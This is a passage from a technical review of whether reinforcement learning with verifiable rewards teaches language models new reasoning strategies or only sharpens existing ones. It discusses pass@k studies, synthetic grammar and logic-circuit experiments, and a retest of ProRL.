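When all eight sampled responses to a problem are wrong, GRPO makes no update, because subtracting the group's average reward from each response's reward leaves zero. Yuan and colleagues instead give +1 for a correct response and −1 for a wrong one, without subtracting the average. Eight wrong responses then produce an update that makes those responses less likely. Because the probabilities of all possible responses must add up to 1, others become more likely, possibly including a correct response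 that the model has not yet sampled.

Suppose a model gives one wrong answer 90% of the time, another wrong answer 9% of the time and the correct answer 1% of the time. If all eight rollouts give the first answer and receive −1, one gradient step of size 1 in a simple softmax over the three answers lowers the first answer's probability to 88.2%, raises the second's to 10.7% and raises the correct answer's to 1.09%.

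Most of the freed probability goes to the second wrong answer, because the update contains no information about which alternative is right. If the model starts sampling that answer, later updates can suppress it too. The correct answer becomes more likely as the wrong ones are eliminated, and this works better when the model has only a few plausible mistakes.

### Rare successes that training doesn't see

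*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) studies the same crossing of pass@k curves under the name "pass@k inversion". Zhou's explanation resembles that of Kim and colleagues, but Zhou identifies in advance the problems most at risk. The starting model solves these "boundary" problems in at least about 0.2% but less than 10% of attempts. The lower limit corresponds to a 40% chance of at least one success in 256 attempts.

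If a model solves a problem in 1% of its attempts, 92% of groups of eight attempts will contain no correct solution. The correct solution can therefore become even less likely before the model has sampled it often enough for RL to reinforce it.

Zhou trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on competition problems, using three random seeds. Average pass@1 rose from 10.2% to 25.1%, while pass@256 fell from 69.1% to 68.3%, a drop about as large as the variation between seeds. On the boundary problems alone, pass@256 fell by 39 percentage points. This larger drop supports the explanation, but the counts behind it are hard to reconcile. Zhou reports an average of 654 lost boundary problems but only 201 lost problems overall, even though the boundary problems are a subset of the whole set.

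Zhou's remedy, Per-Problem Base Anchoring, draws eight responses to each training problem from a frozen copy of the starting model. If at least one is correct, GRPO trains on the problem as usual. If none is correct, the update only penalises the policy for moving away from the frozen copy on that problem. With this change, pass@1 averaged 29.0% and pass@256 averaged 73.0%. Both measures were higher than with ordinary GRPO in every seed.

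When the model fails a problem eight times, Zhou keeps it close to its original behaviour, while Yuan and colleagues push it away from the wrong responses it has just given. Both report better coverage than standard training, so the improvement doesn't depend on one particular treatment of failures.

### Is reinforcement learning itself to blame?

Supervised training can narrow coverage too. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter model on a stronger model's solutions, using only questions that the smaller model had already solved at least once. Its accuracy on MATH500 rose from 60% to 68%, but it gave no correct responses to seven of the 18 test questions that it had answered correctly one to four times before the training. Chance might explain only two or three such losses.

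A published model distilled from about 800,000 DeepSeek-R1 responses lost only two of the same 18 questions. It solved 70.0% of AIME 2025 problems within 256 attempts, compared with 56.7% for the starting model. Kim and colleagues conclude that distillation expands the range of problems a model can solve only when it adds new knowledge. But their own model was trained on at most 30,000 responses to easier questions, so the amount and difficulty of the data could also explain the difference.

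Longer RL runs can also narrow the range of problems a model solves. When Wu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model with DAPO, its pass@256 on OlympiadBench fell from 88.0% to 86.7% by step 30 and to 79.7% by step 300. On AIME 2025, it rose from 70.0% to 73.3% at some intermediate checkpoints but ended at 66.7%. In one of Zhou's runs, pass@1 was 25.0% at both step 300 and step 1,000, but pass@256 fell from 70.2% to 68.4%.

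The results for KL penalties conflict. Yue and colleagues found that a penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower. In a single run by Zhou with a coefficient of 0.035, pass@256 rose to 70.3% and pass@1 fell to 23.8%. An entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for staying varied, had a similar effect, with pass@256 at 70.8% and pass@1 at 22.9%. Yue and colleagues also increased rollouts per problem from 8 to 32, which improved pass@k slightly, but the base model still solved more problems than the trained model when both had enough attempts.

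Zhu and colleagues (2025) proposed a different remedy, in which the model learns more from failures than from successes. Yuan and colleagues tested a version that gives each correct response 0.3 times its usual weight and keeps wrong responses at full weight. In the zero-success run, the model learned only from failures.

Yuan and colleagues combined the reduced weight for successes with their method, Bayesian Boundary Gating, which uses a problem's eight rollouts to estimate how much a higher success rate would still improve pass@k. In the main runs, which used k = 16, the method gave no weight to problems with four or more successes and about two-thirds of the weight to problems with none. The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved within 256 attempts.

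| Benchmark | Starting model | REINFORCE | Reduced weight, 20 passes | Reduced weight, 5 passes | Boundary Gating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 96.2 | 92.0 | 94.4 | 96.6 | 96.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 78.5 | 68.7 | 73.7 | 77.4 | 78.5 |
| Minerva | 80.9 | 72.4 | 77.9 | 79.4 | 81.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 53.3 | 50.0 | 53.3 | 53.3 | 63.3 |

Giving successes less weight recovered part of the coverage that REINFORCE lost, and stopping after five passes recovered more. Boundary Gating matched the starting model to within a couple of problems on the first three benchmarks and clearly exceeded it only on AIME 2025, where ten percentage points is three problems. With a single attempt, it was somewhat less accurate than GRPO. On OlympiadBench, its pass@1 was 37.1%, compared with 39.6% for GRPO and 28.5% for the starting model.

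Several other groups change the objective itself, so that training maximises pass@k instead of average reward. For a problem with success rate p, the gradient becomes

$$\nabla\left[1-(1-p)^k\right] = k(1-p)^{k-1}\,\nabla p$$

With k = 8, a problem the model solves 2% of the time gets a weight of about 6.9 and one it solves 30% of the time gets about 0.66, so the harder problem counts more than ten times as much. But the formula only rescales each problem's ordinary gradient ∇p, so it cannot point towards a correct solution that the model has not sampled. Yuan and colleagues cite Yu (2025), who argues that pass@k is more useful for diagnosing poor exploration than as a training objective. They included none of these objectives in their own comparison.

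Together, these results suggest that large losses of coverage come from common recipes and long training, and are avoidable in RL. Most remedies restore a model's coverage to about where it started. The best evidence that a remedy can go further is Zhou's improvement from 69.1% to 73.0%, which held across three seeds. Zhou and Yuan's group tested remedies only on 7-billion-parameter Qwen models and mathematics problems, so it is unclear whether they work as well for larger models or other tasks.

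### What a net loss leaves open

A model can learn to solve new problems even as its pass@k falls, because the change in pass@k is the net of gains and losses. Yuan and colleagues tracked 976 problems from Minerva, OlympiadBench and AIME 2025 through a standard RL run. The starting model had failed all 256 attempts at 265 of them, and the trained model solved 38 of those. But the trained model failed all 256 attempts at 152 problems that the starting model had solved. The net loss of 114 would have been the same if the model had lost 114 problems and gained none.

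Yuan and colleagues take the 38 gains as evidence that RL expanded what the model could do, but many of them may be due to chance. If a model's success rate on a problem hasn't changed, a single success is as likely to occur before training as after it. Only three of the 38 problems had at least five correct responses after training. For any one problem chosen in advance, five successes would all occur after training by chance about 3% of the time, so a few such cases are unsurprising among hundreds of problems. The evidence for the losses is stronger, since 32 of the lost problems had at least five correct responses before training.

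The sharpening claim rests on more than net loss. Yue and colleagues also compared the models' results problem by problem and found almost no problems that only the trained model solved. Yuan and colleagues' argument weakens the inference from falling pass@k, but it doesn't account for that finding.

Kim and colleagues found another sign that RL had changed the model's solutions. When they fine-tuned the starting model on up to eight of its own correct responses per training question, its test accuracy rose only from 62.6% to 63.4%. When they fine-tuned it on correct responses from the RL-trained model instead, accuracy rose to 74.2%, almost matching the RL-trained model's 74.8%. The RL-trained model's responses were not longer than the starting model's, and they contained fewer words such as "wait".

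They conclude that RL produced high-quality responses absent from the starting model's distribution. The experiment shows that the two sets of responses differed in value as training material, but does not show that the starting model could never have written the better ones. It may have written them occasionally, among many correct answers with weaker reasoning, in which case a sample of eight per question would have included few of them.

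## How training can combine known steps into new strategies

Kim and colleagues couldn't rule out that their starting model already wrote the better solutions occasionally, and the same doubt applies to most studies of released models. The pretraining text can run to trillions of tokens, and developers seldom publish it, so outsiders can't check whether it contained a given strategy. Several groups have therefore built small artificial worlds and written all the training data themselves. If the data contain only single steps and a model later combines them, it did not copy the combination. Researchers can then sample the starting model to see whether it already combined the steps before RL.

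The triangle solution to the square-root problem combines three known steps: Pythagoras's theorem, the sum of the first n odd numbers, and the fact that a straight line is the shortest path between two points. All three almost certainly appear many times in a base model's training data. It is uncertain whether rewards for correct answers can teach the model to combine them.

### A grammar with known rules

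In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) built such a world from a rewrite grammar, a set of rules for replacing one letter with a string of letters. For example, c might expand to ae, and a to bc. The rules also work backwards, so ae can contract to c, and bc to a. Their alphabet had 20 letters, each with one to three expansions. No two rules produced the same string, so every contraction had only one possible result.

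They trained a small transformer from scratch on random chains of 5 to 50 steps. Each step applied one rule at one place, and the text recorded the word before, the rule, and the word after. For RL, they expanded a single letter several times and asked the model to contract the resulting word back to that letter. A rollout received a reward of 1 if its steps had the right layout and ended in the right letter. The reward did not depend on whether the steps obeyed the rules, so an invalid jump to the right letter would also have been rewarded.

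The model had only 256 tokens per attempt, which is enough to solve level 1 problems by contracting one rule at a time. Level 2 problems need one more contraction than the limit allows, level 3 problems need two more, and so on up to level 5. RL training used problems from levels 1 to 3, and the tests used new problems from all five levels.

A model can get around the limit by combining steps. To contract bae one rule at a time, it turns ae into c, which leaves bc, then turns bc into a. Writing "bae becomes a" as one step gives the same result and saves a line. Abdulsalam and colleagues call this a macro contraction. They also count parallel contractions, which apply separate rules at once, such as turning dffae into bc by contracting dff to b and ae to c. A contraction that is neither a single rule nor one of these combinations is spurious. A program can sort every contraction into one of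 these types, but nobody can reliably do the same for steps in ordinary mathematical prose.

With 1,024 attempts per problem, the pretrained model solved 10 of 16 problems at level 1, three at level 2, one at level 3 and none at levels 4 and 5. After RL, the model solved problems at levels 4 and 5 within 16 attempts, so training expanded the set of problems it could solve within 1,024 attempts. The pretrained model failed all 32,768 attempts at those two levels, so its average success rate there is below one in 10,000 at 95% confidence.

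Early in training, successful rollouts consisted mostly of single-rule contractions. Macros began to spread around iteration 5,000 and overtook single-rule steps by about iteration 12,500, while parallel contractions became more common later. The model kept finding new macros throughout training, but by the end it had already used most of the macros it wrote at earlier checkpoints. Because it was reusing these procedures on new problems, they were strategies rather than lucky shortcuts.

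### Learning from failures as well as successes

Abdulsalam and colleagues also trained a copy of the model by rejection fine-tuning (RFT), which samples rollouts, keeps the successful ones and trains the model to imitate them. Both methods used the same problems, with four rollouts per problem. RFT improved faster at first but then levelled off, while RL kept improving. RL's lead over RFT was largest on the hardest problems.

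RL produced more valid combinations than RFT and far fewer spurious steps. RFT also produced many shortcuts, but most were spurious, so the number of shortcuts tried does not alone explain the difference.

The likely reason is that GRPO also learns from failed rollouts. Take any feature of a rollout, such as a particular macro. In a group of G rollouts with n successes, let k⁺ be the number of successes that contain the feature and k⁻ the number of failures that contain it. Each success has an advantage of √((G−n)/n) and each failure has one of −√(n/(G−n)). Adding up the advantages of all rollouts with the feature gives

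$$\sqrt{n(G-n)}\left(\frac{k^+}{n} - \frac{k^-}{G-n}\right)$$

So GRPO makes a feature more likely if it is more common among the successes than among the failures for the same problem. Suppose two of four rollouts succeed, and a spurious step appears in one success and both failures. The bracket is 1/2 − 2/2 = −0.5, so GRPO makes the step less likely. RFT never uses the failures, so it trains the model to copy the spurious step along with the rest of the successful rollout. A macro that appears in both successes and neither failure scores +1 and becomes more common under either method.

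This calculation leaves out clipping, the KL penalty and the effect of shared weights. Abdulsalam and colleagues also show that with unlimited samples and very small updates, RFT would push the model in the same direction as the basic policy gradient. The two methods differ in practice because RFT repeatedly copies small batches of imperfect successes.

### What pretraining had to supply

Because the researchers generated the pretraining data, they could also change it and test which features of the data the later strategies depended on. They varied how strongly the random chains favoured contractions. If a word allows three expansions and one contraction, an unweighted generator picks the contraction a quarter of the time. With the default weight of 4, it does so four times in seven.

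Models pretrained with low weights never reliably developed macros or parallel contractions during RL, while those pretrained with higher weights developed them earlier and in greater numbers. A higher weight makes contractions more common overall and also makes one contraction more likely to follow another. To separate these effects, Abdulsalam and colleagues built a data set with about as many contractions as the weight of 2 produced, but fewer in a row. RL on the model pretrained on this data went much as it did at the lowest weight.

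The model therefore needed practice at contracting several times in a row before RL could teach it to do two contractions at once. No pretraining example showed the combined step, but many showed the sequence that it shortens. The model could learn from these examples that contracting ae and then bc is useful, so during RL it only had to learn that it could skip writing the word in between.

### From letters to logic circuits

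In the grammar, every macro is a fixed string of letters, so the model might have memorised a list of rewarded strings. Abdulsalam and colleagues tested this on logic circuit simplification with Qwen3-4B, a pretrained language model about 100 times larger. A circuit might define g₁ as B ⊕ B and g₂ as A ⊕ g₁, where ⊕ means "exactly one of the two is true". A step-by-step solution first shows that g₁ is always false and then that g₂ equals A. A macro replaces A ⊕ (B ⊕ B) with A in one step.

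They replaced the gate names with meaningless tokens and used SFT to teach the model what each token meant and how to remove one gate at a time. They then trained it with GRPO, rewarding correct final answers within a 128-token limit. They tested 40 circuits at each of five levels. Circuits at the lowest level can be solved step by step within the limit, while those at the other levels require the model to save one, two, three or four lines.

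After SFT, the model solved 39 of 40 circuits at the lowest level but rarely solved harder ones, even with 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 circuits at the four harder levels with only 16 attempts. Each of those solutions contained at least one valid macro, and a program confirmed that every step was correct.

The variable names changed from problem to problem, so a memorised string would have been useless. The table shows how often the trained model used each kind of macro correctly on test circuits where that macro applied. X and Y can stand for any part of a circuit, ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or", and ¬ means "not".

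| Simplification | Needed during RL | Used correctly |
|---|---|---|
| X ⊕ (Y ⊕ Y) becomes X | Yes | 20 of 20 |
| X ∧ (Y ⊕ ¬Y) becomes X | Yes | 22 of 22 |
| X ∨ (Y ⊕ Y) becomes X | No | 7 of 9 |
| (X ∧ Y) ∨ X becomes X | No | 0 of 11 |

Training never required the third simplification, but it works like the first two, by removing a part that is always true or always false. RL taught the model an operation general enough to extend to this closely related case, but the model never used the fourth simplification, which rests on a different idea.

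This experiment is less controlled than the one with the grammar. Qwen3-4B's training data surely included Boolean algebra, so once SFT had taught the model what the tokens meant, it may have been able to connect them to simplifications it knew under other names. SFT had also just trained it to remove one gate per line, so its failures may partly reflect that recent training. If a prompt to combine steps or a few examples produced the same macros, RL would have been eliciting an ability the model already had.

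### Teaching functions one at a time

*From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known experiment on composition. (The 2026 study of overtraining is a separate paper whose first two authors are also named Yuan and Chen.) The experiment uses 25 functions that transform strings of letters and have meaningless names such as func_16. One function removes repeated neighbouring letters, and another reverses the string. Applied in that order, they turn "tiheass" into "tiheas" and then into "saehit".

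In the first stage of the experiment, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct learned what each function does through RFT on single-function problems. The researchers showed the model the function definitions while it generated solutions, then removed the definitions before training so that it had to remember them. In the second stage, they split the functions into two sets, ran RL on problems built from one set and tested the model on compositions of the other. A problem's level is the number of functions it uses. The table gives accuracy on the test problems after three versions of the second stage.

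| Test problems | RL on single functions | RL on pairs | RFT on pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two functions | under 25% | 64% | 15% |
| Three functions | near zero | 27% | at most 2.6% |

RL on pairs of functions, alone or mixed with single functions, also raised accuracy on four-function problems from about 1% to 15%, although the model had never trained on more than two functions at a time. Yuan and colleagues conclude that RL teaches composition if the training problems require it, and that imitating correct answers does not.

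Yuan and colleagues also compared the models' pass@k. On problems with one or two functions, the starting model caught up as the number of attempts grew, as in the results of Yue and colleagues. On harder problems, the trained model's lead grew with more attempts. With five functions, it rose from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024. Yuan and colleagues take this as clear evidence of a new skill. They argue that earlier studies missed it because they tested models on problems the base model could already solve.

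A growing lead is weaker evidence than it seems, because any improvement from one very low success rate to another produces a lead that first widens with more attempts and later closes. For example, if training raises a problem's success rate from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000, the lead is 0.09 percentage points with one attempt and 54 points with 1,024, but with 50,000 attempts both models would almost certainly solve the problem. The results do show expansion at about 1,000 attempts, the budget that Yuan and colleagues chose as practically meaningful.

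To study the models' mistakes, Yuan and colleagues had another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, classify responses to three-function problems. In more than half of its responses, the starting model ignored the composition, for example by working out only one of the functions. RL on single functions and RFT on pairs did not change this pattern. After RL on pairs, the model never ignored the composition, and its most common error was getting one of the functions wrong.

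This changes the model's procedure as well as its accuracy. But the model may have ignored the composition because of the first stage, which trained it on about 116,000 solutions that each used a single function. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on a lot of code has already seen nested functions. Abdulsalam and colleagues raise a similar objection, that composition in a large pretrained model is hard to distinguish from patterns its pretraining already supported.

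The skill also carried over to a different task. In Countdown, a model must combine given numbers to reach a target, such as making 99 from 95, 14 and 18 (95 + 18 − 14). A model that had learned the basics of both tasks by RFT solved about 17% of three-number problems. RL on string functions, including pairs of them, raised this to 35% without any RL on Countdown. A model given the same RL without having learned the basics of Countdown failed completely. RL on string functions therefore taught something general about carrying out several steps, which helped only when the model knew the steps.

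### When better steps are enough

Yuan and colleagues found that RL on single functions barely improved composition, but in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) found large gains from training on single steps alone. They start from the same arithmetic as the example of 200 decisions. If the accuracy of each of five steps rises from 30% to 70%, the success rate for all five steps rises from 0.24% to 17%. They call the buildup of errors over a long chain a multiplicative barrier.

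Researchers invented four algebraic systems that models were unlikely to have seen before. In one, instructions are moves forward or back, with distances written in base 7 using letters for digits. FWD(ad) is 3 steps forward and BACK(ef) is 33 steps back, so together they make BACK(ec), 30 steps back. The researchers trained Llama, Qwen and Gemma models for 100 GRPO steps on problems with one such operation, then tested them on problems that chained two to five.

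Of the test problems that a starting model failed in all 128 attempts, 22.6% had a success rate of at least 12.5% after RL, and the average for that group was about 60%. Wang and colleagues also measured the accuracy of each step separately and multiplied the results. The product correlated with accuracy on the whole problem, with coefficients between 0.69 and 0.96, as expected if better steps were driving the improvement. However, Llama and Gemma models lost accuracy on certain operations they had been good at, while Qwen models mostly kept theirs.

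Wang and colleagues call this a new capability because they consider a capability absent if a model fails despite exhaustive sampling. But their 128 attempts are far from exhaustive. At the 0.24% success rate in their example, a model would solve the problem 27% of the time with 128 attempts and 92% of the time with 1,024. Most of what they measured may therefore count as expansion when the model gets 128 attempts, but as sharpening when it gets a few thousand.

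The two studies probably disagree because their starting models failed for different reasons. A chain of additions is a familiar problem, and a model that already works through it in order only needs to make fewer mistakes. Yuan's model did not treat the functions as a chain, so better accuracy on each function helped little.

Other experiments suggest that this second situation is common. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on separate mathematical skills and found that the gains seldom carried over to problems that combined them. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) removed a third of the basic skills from the RL data. Adding them back as isolated exercises did not help much on longer combinations, but adding back worked combinations did. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports the same asymmetry and finds that training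 on combined tasks also improves the individual skills.

It is less clear whether RL can teach a model to combine skills it has never combined before. Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, report that RL produced new combinations of two kinds of reasoning, recalling stored facts and using facts in the prompt, only if the model had first mastered each one separately. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that RL on problems with three to five parts improved performance when the earlier SFT had included some two-part problems, but not when it had covered only the single parts. The paper describes this lack of improvement as being in tension with Yuan and colleagues. The results are consistent if RL needs an occasional successful combination to reinforce. Pretraining could enable an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to produce some, while a model without such experience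 might never produce one.

### Room to improve and problems within reach

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, studied when RL raises pass@128 and when it raises only pass@1. They pretrained models with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of generated word problems, each requiring 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. They then ran GRPO on problems from four difficulty ranges and tested the resulting models on problems with up to 20 operations. A solution counted as correct only if every step and the answer were right, so lucky guesses could not inflate the scores.

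On problems with 2 to 10 operations, RL improved pass@1 but never pass@128, whichever range of problem lengths it trained on. The pretrained model already solved nearly all of these problems within 128 attempts. On longer problems, RL raised pass@128 by up to 42%, most reliably when the training problems had 11 to 14 operations. The pretrained model sometimes solved problems of that length within 128 attempts. Training on them also improved performance on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the pretrained model almost never solved.

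Zhang and colleagues conclude from this that pretraining must leave room for improvement and that the RL problems must lie at the model's "edge of competence", where it usually fails but sometimes succeeds. The arithmetic of informative groups also predicts the second condition. The first condition explains much of the conflict between earlier studies, because Yue and colleagues tested mathematics and programming, which pretraining covers heavily, while the studies in which RL expanded models' abilities mostly used tasks that pretraining barely covers.

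A second experiment measured how much prior exposure RL needs. The pretraining data contained word problems of all lengths in one setting, such as animals in a zoo, and only two-operation problems in another, such as teachers in a school. When the second setting made up 0.1% of the data or less, RL did not transfer the longer procedures to it. At 1%, the transfer worked even for problems with 20 operations. Pretraining therefore had to include the basic steps in the second setting, but not the long solutions.

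The researchers also compared RL with mid-training, a further stage of next-token training on data close to the RL problems. With a fixed amount of compute, using most of it for mid-training and a little for RL gave the best pass@1 on problems with 11 to 14 operations. Using most of it for RL worked better on the longest problems, where RL after some mid-training still beat RL alone by 10.8%. RL was most useful for extending procedures beyond the length of any worked example.

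### The same trade-off in chess

Chess allows a similar test with human data. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on games from the website Lichess. They then used SFT to teach the models to write out possible continuations before choosing a move. After that, they used GRPO to train the models on puzzles, giving a reward only if every move matched the solution.

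They compared 36 combinations of pretraining and RL and fitted a formula for pass@1 after RL:

$$R = f(L) + g(N, T)\,\left(\log_{10} C_{\text{RL}} - \log_{10} C_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

Here L is the model's loss on held-out games after pretraining, N is its number of parameters, T is the number of pretraining tokens, and C_RL is the compute used for RL, measured relative to a fixed reference amount C_ref. A lower pretraining loss predicted a better result at any given amount of RL. With more pretraining tokens, each tenfold increase in RL also brought a larger gain. The formula applies only while scores are still rising steadily.

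When total compute was small, using nearly all of it for pretraining gave the best pass@1. As total compute grew, the best share for RL rose, from 5% to 32% for a model with 20 million parameters. For the larger models, RL barely changed pass@16, and more pretraining often improved it more than the same amount of compute used for RL. A 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematical text showed the same relationship between pretraining loss and pass@1 after RL.

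Shen and colleagues then looked at how the probability of each legal move changed. If RL only sharpened the policy evenly, the new probabilities would be a power of the old ones, as in Karan and Du's sampling method. That formula fitted only moderately well, and the best-fitting exponent varied a lot between positions. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that were already likely. On hard ones, it often raised a correct move from below 5% into the model's top three, but it also often strengthened a wrong move that was already likely. These opposite effects help explain why pass@16 barely changed.

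Repeated attempts can still turn up many moves with a probability below 5%. A 4% move, for example, appears within 16 attempts almost half the time. The changes in the written reasoning were also limited. After RL, the models considered a wider range of moves and were better at judging them, but they did not look further ahead and still struggled to find lines longer than five moves.

### Was the combination there all along?

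A language model gives every finite text a nonzero probability. Supporters of the sharpening claim can therefore reply to all of these experiments that "bae becomes a" was always among the model's possible outputs and RL only made it common, and no experiment could count against that reply.

The reply is more interesting when applied to individual macros instead of whole solutions. Suppose the pretrained model writes a macro in 1% of the places where one would help, and each macro saves one line. A level 2 problem needs one macro, so about one attempt in 100 succeeds, which is often enough for RL to learn from. A level 5 problem needs four, so about one attempt in 100 million succeeds. If RL on easier problems raises the rate of writing macros from 1% to 50%, about 6% of attempts at the level 5 problem succeed, and at least one of 16 attempts succeeds about 64% of the time. By making a rare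 habit more common, RL has also enabled the model to solve a problem it almost never solved before.

Training depended on macros turning up by chance. Abdulsalam and colleagues sampled each token from the model's five most likely choices, so each token in a rewarded macro was already fairly likely when the model wrote it. The dispute, however, is about how likely the macro was before training began. For the grammar, researchers can calculate this exactly by multiplying the pretrained model's probabilities for the macro's tokens. Most people would call a macro with a probability of one in 100 a rare existing strategy. That description would be much harder to defend if the probability were one in a billion and the macro became likely only because RL had first changed the model in other ways.

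The experiments show that rewarding only final answers can lead a model to learn reliable, reusable procedures that appeared in no training example. The resulting model can solve problems in 16 attempts that the starting model failed to solve in 1,024. This refutes the strong form of the sharpening claim, that a model after RL solves only problems its starting model would also solve within about a thousand attempts. Yue and colleagues' findings about released models still stand, because those models trained mostly on problems that left little room to improve.

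Whether a new combination of old steps counts as a new strategy is a matter of definition. People usually say it does when the learner is a person. For example, a student who knows Pythagoras's theorem and can add odd numbers still learns something on first seeing the triangle solution. For an evaluator who wants to know what a model might do after RL, the definition matters less than the fact that sampling whole solutions from the starting model can miss a strategy even when the model can already do every step.

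### How far this carries beyond toy problems

The artificial tasks make composition easier because a prompt such as func_2(func_16(x)) specifies which functions to combine and in what order. In the square-root problem, the difficult part is realising that Pythagoras's theorem is relevant. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) cites work by Qin and colleagues (2025), who separated planning a solution from executing it and found that RL mostly improved execution, while weak planning limited the models on less familiar problems. *OMEGA* likewise found that accuracy stayed near zero in most settings on problems that required a qualitatively new approach.

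Countdown is a somewhat harder test because the model must choose its own operations. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) represents each solution as a tree whose branches are smaller calculations. After RL, models used tree shapes that had not appeared in training and solved problems with more numbers than they had trained on. They learned shallow, balanced trees before deep, lopsided ones, and remained unreliable on some of the lopsided shapes.

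The tight token limits are also artificial. In the grammar and the circuits, the model had to combine steps because it had no space to write them out. Ordinary RLVR usually allows thousands of tokens, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero's rollouts grew longer during training. A model that can write out every step has much less need to learn macros. Longer rollouts may favour other combinations, such as trying a method, checking the result and switching to another, but the grammar study didn't test those.

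The most realistic evidence comes from *Composition-RL* (2026), which joined ordinary mathematics problems so that the answer to one became a number in the next. Compared with RL on the original separate problems, training on chains of two raised accuracy on chains of three from 40% to 69% for a model with 4 billion parameters and from 58% to 78% for one with 30 billion. This shows that practice at combining problems helps models much larger than those in the grammar and word-problem experiments, on mathematics that wasn't written for the experiment. Because the percentages are average accuracies, they don't show whether the starting models could have solved the same chains with more attempts.

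## Whether expansion appears in practical models and agents

Most practical RL runs leave the same doubt as *Composition-RL*, because developers usually report single-attempt accuracy. ProRL, the long Nvidia run that lost more questions than it gained in the matched comparison, is an exception because some of the developers who claimed expansion later helped retest the claim with far more attempts.

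### One model, two readings

In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small Qwen model that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's worked solutions. They trained it for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. This was a long run for an open research project, though DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps. The puzzles came from Reasoning Gym, a collection of programs that generate problems and check the answers.

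To keep such a long run from stalling, they used GRPO with the looser Clip-Higher rule and DAPO's filter to remove uninformative groups. They kept a KL penalty but periodically reset the reference copy, as DeepSeek did with R1-Zero.

Liu and colleagues reported that the trained model solved many tasks every time that the starting model failed no matter how many samples they drew. They concluded that RL can give a model solution methods it lacked at the start if the model trains long enough on unfamiliar tasks.

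Wu and colleagues retested this on Reasoning Gym with between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts per problem, concentrating on tasks that the ProRL team had described as hard for the starting model. On nine tasks, including the dice problems, the starting model eventually solved as many problems as ProRL. ProRL still solved more on three other tasks and solved fewer on another three. The table shows the percentage of problems solved on three of the nine tasks where the models tied, then on all six where they differed.

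| Task | Start, one attempt | ProRL, one attempt | Largest budget | Start, largest budget | ProRL, largest budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring (hard) | 12 | 96 | 2,048 | 100 | 100 |
| Geometry (hard) | 16 | 55 | 4,096 | 100 | 100 |
| Palindromes | 15 | 92 | 1,024 | 100 | 100 |
| arc_1d | 1 | 4 | 2,048 | 57 | 68 |
| boxnet | 2 | 10 | 16,384 | 35 | 49 |
| graph_color_vertex20 | 0 | 88 | 4,096 | 90 | 100 |
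| leg_counting | 4 | 28 | 1,024 | 40 | 30 |
| family_relationships | 14 | 84 | 1,024 | 100 | 88 |
| power_function | 47 | 62 | 1,024 | 100 | 90 |

Of ProRL's three remaining leads, the one on boxnet, a planning task, is the best candidate for a gain that more sampling would not soon erase. Only this lead kept growing, from 11 percentage points at 1,024 attempts to 15 at 16,384. On arc_1d, which involves transforming a row of digits, the lead shrank from 30 points at 32 attempts to 11 at 2,048. In graph_color_vertex20, the model must colour a network of 20 points so that no two linked points share a colour. The starting model rose from 41% at 1,024 attempts to 76% at 2,048 and 90% at 4,096, so a few more doublings would probably close the gap.

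Answer formats complicate all these comparisons. The starting model often wrote answers that the original checker would have rejected, such as "k h g a g h k" instead of "khgaghk", or "561 = 3 × 11 × 17" where the checker accepted only the right-hand side. ProRL, which had been trained on Reasoning Gym, mostly used the expected format. Wu and colleagues clarified the prompts and made the checker more tolerant before their tests. It is unclear how much of the gap that Liu and colleagues saw came from formatting. Boxnet answers have an especially awkward format, a list of key–value pairs, and Wu and colleagues suggest that better formatting may explain some of the remaining leads. They also suggest that RL made the model better at coordinating operations it could already perform separately.

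On leg_counting, ProRL solved 28% of the problems with one attempt, 30% with two, and no more with up to 1,024. The starting model's share rose slowly from 4% to 40% over the same range. RL had made the model reliable on some of these problems, but its attempts at the rest had almost no useful variety.

Wu and colleagues also calculated how likely the two models were to generate solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. On the very few OlympiadBench questions that only ProRL solved, RL made Claude's solutions more likely, lowering their perplexity from 1.65 to 1.38. On AIME 2024 questions that neither model solved, RL made Claude's solutions less likely, raising their perplexity from 8.8 to 14.9.

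The same run supports both sides because they consider different numbers of attempts and ask different questions. With 128 attempts, the starting model solved 32% of the dice problems and 25% of the 20-point colouring problems, while the model trained with ProRL solved every problem in both sets. This is a large expansion for anyone limited to 128 attempts. The stronger claim, that no amount of sampling would have helped the starting model, is false for the nine tasks where the starting model caught up.

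### Hints for problems that every attempt fails

ProRL relied on the policy's own successes. When the policy has none, a trainer can add a hint to the prompt. Nath, Lau and colleagues at Scale AI (2025) studied RL with and without hints in *Adaptive Guidance Accelerates Reinforcement Learning of Reasoning Models*. Their models had 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and they used more than 500,000 problems in mathematics, science and programming.

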